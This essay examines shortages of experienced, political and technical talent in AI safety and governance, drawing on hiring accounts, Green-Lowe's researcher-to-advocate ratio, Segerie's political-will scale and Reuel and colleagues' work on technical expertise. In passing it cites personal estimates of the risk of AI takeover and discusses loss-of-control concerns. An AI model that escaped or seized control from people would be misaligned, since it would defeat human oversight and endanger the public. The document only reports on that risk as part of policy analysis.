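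Gergő Gáspár spoke to dozens of professionals at effective altruism conferences who wanted to move into AI safety. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (2025), he writes that they usually take an introductory course, decide to change careers, apply for very competitive jobs and get rejected early without explanation, sometimes for posts well below their level of experience.

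Gáspár thinks many of these people have the skills but lack what he calls context, which includes knowing what the organisations do and why, the main arguments about catastrophic risk, and the history and culture of effective altruism. He expects context to matter most in management and in big-picture policy and strategy research, and less in specialist subjects such as information security. For senior posts, he expects hiring managers to choose a less experienced person who has context over a veteran who might argue with them about which risks matter. An employer could reject several capable managers for this reason and then honestly report a shortage of senior candidates.

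Outsiders also never hear about many of the jobs. Gáspár guesses that employers fill 30–50% of paid posts without an open hiring round. Someone who replied to him put the figure at over 80% for senior posts and about 20% for junior ones. Both estimates are impressions, but if they are roughly right, experienced people lose more than juniors do by not knowing anyone in the field.

A 2026 forum post adds that good senior managers have little time for reading lists and courses, but are used to learning unfamiliar subjects quickly. They usually get new jobs through headhunters or former colleagues, and don't expect to compete with 200 other applicants. The author therefore wants employers to look for proven managers, check that they care about the mission, and let them learn the subject on the job. The post offers no data on how well such hires do.

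Max Schons, who interviewed senior people in AI assurance (the work of testing and checking AI systems), puts more weight on what employers offer. In *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, he says these people want at least two years of secure funding, a job with enough responsibility to look impressive on a CV, and reasonable pay. He suggests that a pay cut of about 50% is the most an employer can reasonably ask for. The best people lose the most by moving, because nonprofits rarely offer the bonuses or shares that often make up most of their earnings elsewhere.

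According to Schons, funders already meet these needs for their own staff. He says Open Philanthropy pays senior programme officers $250,000 to $400,000. But funders often give organisations one-year grants, which are too short for them to promise anyone a two-year job.

By this standard, every fellowship for experienced people is too short, since none guarantees more than 12 months, and some also pay too little. An engineer earning $300,000 would take a 37% pay cut on Horizon's minimum salary for senior fellows and a 68% cut on the annual equivalent of the IAPS senior stipend. But IAPS still found ten senior fellows for 2026, so two years cannot be a firm minimum for everyone. Schons doesn't say how many people he interviewed, and people in AI assurance may have better offers from industry than former diplomats do.

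These explanations are compatible with a senior talent gap. GovAI itself says experienced people lack context and a clear route into the field. But the explanations imply different remedies. A course or placement could help a good deal if Gáspár is right, whereas if Schons is right, someone could finish the course, understand the field well and still turn down the job.

The best defence of employers comes from an unnamed AI governance grantmaker whom Zurek interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. When funders hire grantmakers, they often have to choose between an inexperienced person who shares their goals and an experienced person from outside the community. The grantmaker said that the outsiders do not always succeed in the job. Experience does not give a candidate initiative or mission alignment (agreement with the organisation's goals). The grantmaker therefore thought that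 funders usually do better to hire someone young and let them learn the job. Moving a senior person into grantmaking from elsewhere in AI safety also has a drawback, because that person is probably already doing valuable work.

This is a reasonable argument about grantmaking, where someone with the wrong goals could misdirect millions of dollars. It is weaker for a finance director or a government relations specialist, whose work is easier to check. The argument is also one person's opinion, and Zurek notes that the grantmaker started in grantmaking early in their career. The grantmaker gave no figures on how many outside hires failed. MATS found that technical AI safety organisations often succeeded when they tried recruiting managers from outside the field.

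Employers may also be asking for more familiarity with the community than they need. A hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group told Gáspár that candidates had to take the risks seriously and have thought about them, but did not have to know the community's vocabulary, people or events. An employer who tested only for that would find more of the experienced candidates acceptable. Another person who replied connects lobbyists who have 20 to 40 years of experience with organisations that need help on a particular policy. Such short projects let an organisation use an expert without trusting them with its strategy.

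### Too much research and too little advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. In 2025 he argued that the field had far too many researchers for its number of advocates, who try to persuade officials to adopt particular policies. He estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) relies on the same estimate.

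Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A full-time surveyor makes the work of 1,000 builders more useful, but if only two people are on the site, both should be building. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had written up in detail or taken to politicians. He also found that congressional offices often lacked basic information. For example, in December 2024 at least five were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

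Green-Lowe calculated his ratio from organisations' websites and staff profiles on LinkedIn, sorting people mostly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications and engagement as advocates. He estimated how managers divided their time and split support staff between the two groups in proportion. He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and people who recruit or train others. He did not publish the list, partly to protect organisations that avoid publicity, though he offered to share it with some people who asked.

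His choices about whom to include have little effect on the ratio of researchers to advocates. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting them as researchers instead would raise the ratio to 4.0.

How researchers spend their time matters much more. A policy analyst at a think tank, for example, may regularly brief congressional staff. Green-Lowe calculated that the ratio of researchers to advocates would still be almost three to one if researchers spent 10% of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as full-time advocates. If they spent 30% of their time on it and were equally effective, there would be the equivalent of 142 researchers and 117 advocates, a ratio of 1.2. Green-Lowe has good reasons to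 doubt that they are equally effective, since full-time advocates get more practice and know more people. But job titles don't show how much advocacy researchers do.

Even an accurate ratio of researchers to advocates would not show what the ratio should be. The comparison with surveyors assumes that researchers mainly serve a few dozen advocates, but agency officials and congressional staff also use research, and they far outnumber the advocates. Green-Lowe thinks most papers recommend nothing in particular, and the larger audience does not justify those papers.

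He blames funders' backgrounds for the imbalance. He looked through the public profiles of staff at five AI safety funders and found one person with definite expertise in political advocacy. After giving partial credit for five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience, he counted the equivalent of five political experts and 19 researchers. He chose the weights himself and did not count research at a Washington think tank as political experience. But even if all five borderline cases counted fully as political experts, researchers would still outnumber political experts by more than two to one.

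Green-Lowe also had a grievance against the large funders, most of which had declined to support CAIP. Segerie thought CAIP's strategy was sound but allows that the funders may have had good reasons for declining. Some funders have since looked for the kind of people Green-Lowe wanted. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and in 2026, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it advertised for people with experience in policy and campaigns.

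Green-Lowe's argument conflicts with part of the strong version of the senior-gap claim. If the field already produces more research than anyone uses, hiring more research supervisors will add to the surplus. But he values political experience so highly that at CAIP he hired people with at least a decade on Capitol Hill and regularly followed their advice, despite having degrees in political science and law himself. His account helps to explain why the field might lack people with political experience, because its funders mostly pay for another kind of work. He also wants many researchers to retrain as advocates, which suggests that people new to advocacy can do some of it.

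The grantmaker Zurek interviewed thinks funders lose little by not having advocates on staff, because feedback in policy work is weak and slow, so years of advocacy teach people less than one might expect about which actions worked or which policies reduce catastrophic risk. The grantmaker's evidence is that advocates often strongly disagree with each other.

The grantmaker is probably right that advocates don't learn which policies will prevent a catastrophe. Researchers and grantmakers don't get much feedback on that either, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to advocates. Advocates do get feedback within weeks on smaller questions, such as whether an office returned their call, whether a staff member understood the problem, and whether a senator agreed to sponsor the bill. A funder deciding between two lobbying campaigns would benefit from someone who knew which one was likely to get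 a meeting.

### Too little political will

Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA, thinks governments and companies already know of many useful safety measures but do not apply them. His example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop people from ordering the ingredients of a biological weapon. Experts have long recommended screening, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it is still not compulsory. Segerie warns readers to discount his argument because CeSIA tries to persuade policymakers to take AI risks seriously.

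He measures political will on a four-level scale. At level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem. At level 1, the policymaker is convinced that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. At level 2, the policymaker actively pushes for safety, and at level 3 does so even when it requires sacrifices or nobody else will.

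Segerie says that his typical meeting with a senior policymaker starts below level 0, and that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums are also below it. The US Congress is further along. Forty members, about 7% of Congress, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. That number has been doubling roughly every five and a half months, but he puts only about three members at level 3.

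The congressional figures are easier to check than his memory of private meetings, but a member who discusses a risk in public has not necessarily accepted it. If the number of members who do so kept doubling at the same rate, it would pass 300 within a year and a half, so a lack of basic awareness may soon stop being the main obstacle. Members could take much longer to go from being aware of the risk to casting a politically difficult vote.

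Segerie's evidence from the United Nations is weaker. Of 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI, 518 contained "cyber" and only one contained "takeover". This search missed submissions that described the same danger in other words. A reader had an AI model review all the submissions, and it found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie added this figure to his post, but he still found that under 1% explicitly discussed extinction or human disempowerment. The submissions also came largely from organisations that wanted to influence policy, so they are poor evidence of what policymakers believe.

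Policymakers may also have heard the argument and rejected it. Segerie cites Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who found that people in global policy circles often dismiss talk of very powerful AI as an American idea. Segerie replies that they need to hear the argument from people independent of American companies. If he is right, it matters a great deal who makes the argument, and another junior employee with a good briefing paper may not help much.

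Several commenters on the post doubted that current best practices would be enough. One worried that today's safety tests would not work on AI systems that continue to learn after release. Segerie accepts that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe, but answers that measures such as outside testing and incident reporting would at least show when existing methods were starting to fail.

The company ratings he cites support both sides. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how companies manage AI risks, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practices in the industry would score 59%. Companies could therefore improve a lot without new ideas, but meeting SaferAI's standard in full would take research, or at least practices that no company has tried.

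Good implementation matters too. Segerie cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 7% under a strong international agreement to slow AI development. He later raised the second figure to 19% and said the benefit depended heavily on how well governments carried out the plan. These are personal judgements, but they illustrate how a government could be willing to act and still lack officials who know how to write and enforce the rules.

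Experienced policy people could help build political will as well as use it. Segerie argues that one meeting rarely changes anyone's mind. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes very slightly, by 0.08 standard deviations. Policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from people they trust, and someone who has worked with a committee's staff for ten years starts with an advantage. That person also knows what to ask for once a politician agrees there is a problem.

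But Segerie does not think every advocate needs such a background. He credits one campaigner at the advocacy group ControlAI with bringing together Canadian members of parliament from several parties and prompting hearings on superintelligence. He also says people with technical backgrounds often do well in advocacy, especially when they work with colleagues who know the institutions. So a few experienced people might be able to guide many newer ones, as a manager makes it possible to hire juniors.

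Fellowships in government offices are a poor way to supply these advocates. Horizon's main defence against its critics is that host organisations direct its fellows' work. A fellow can explain a risk when asked, which may help an office reach level 0, but one who used the post to campaign for particular laws would prove the critics right. It makes more sense for advocacy groups to openly hire former congressional staff to do that campaigning.

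### Too little technical expertise

The case for technical expertise is older than GovAI's statement about experienced talent. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) examined AI policies in the United States, the European Union and China, and found that many depended on technical tools that did not exist or did not work reliably. They argued that governments needed technical experts to decide which risks to prioritise, turn policies into specific requirements, and check that companies complied.

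AI governance needs technical experts. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Somebody has to judge whether that threshold is sensible and whether a company's safety tests measure what the company says they do, and a lawyer with 20 years of experience in Brussels may not be able to judge either.

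Reuel and colleagues cite a case from aviation in which engineers at the US regulator did not fully understand the flight-control software on a new version of the Boeing 737 and classified it as low-risk. The software therefore escaped closer scrutiny, and it later contributed to crashes. The engineers had general technical training and worked at an experienced regulator, but they also needed to understand that particular system.

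The paper's evidence of a shortage is thin, as it acknowledges. Its main figure is that under 1% of people who completed AI doctorates in the United States took government jobs, while over 65% went into the private sector. The source dates from 2017, long before governments began to recruit for AI safety institutes. It also covers only what people did straight after their doctorates, so it misses engineers who move into government mid-career. A low share also does not show how many experts governments tried to hire.

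Newer evidence supports the same view but is not much stronger. The unpublished data in Zurek's review and Horizon's call for Rapid Response fellows both suggest a need for technical expertise, but neither shows that it is scarcer than policy experience.

Technical experts need to know how government works, which is why Zwetsloot often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. The right choice depends on the job, because the basics may be enough to write a briefing on export controls but will not be enough to audit a company's safety tests.

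Whether this account contradicts the senior-gap claim depends on who can supply the expertise. Hiring a security engineer with 15 years in industry would ease the shortages of both technical and experienced people. But someone who has just finished a doctorate on testing AI models may know more about that subject than almost anyone in government. If an agency mainly needs that knowledge, it should hire the recent graduate, whom a ten-year experience requirement would exclude.

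Governments can also get some expertise without hiring anyone full-time. Reuel and colleagues suggest that researchers join advisory panels, take sabbaticals in government or help write technical standards. These arrangements would suit people who want to keep an industry salary or an academic career. But Reuel and colleagues also warn that standards bodies rely heavily on the companies that governments want to regulate. A government that borrows all its experts from industry may have nobody independent to tell it when a company's claims are wrong.
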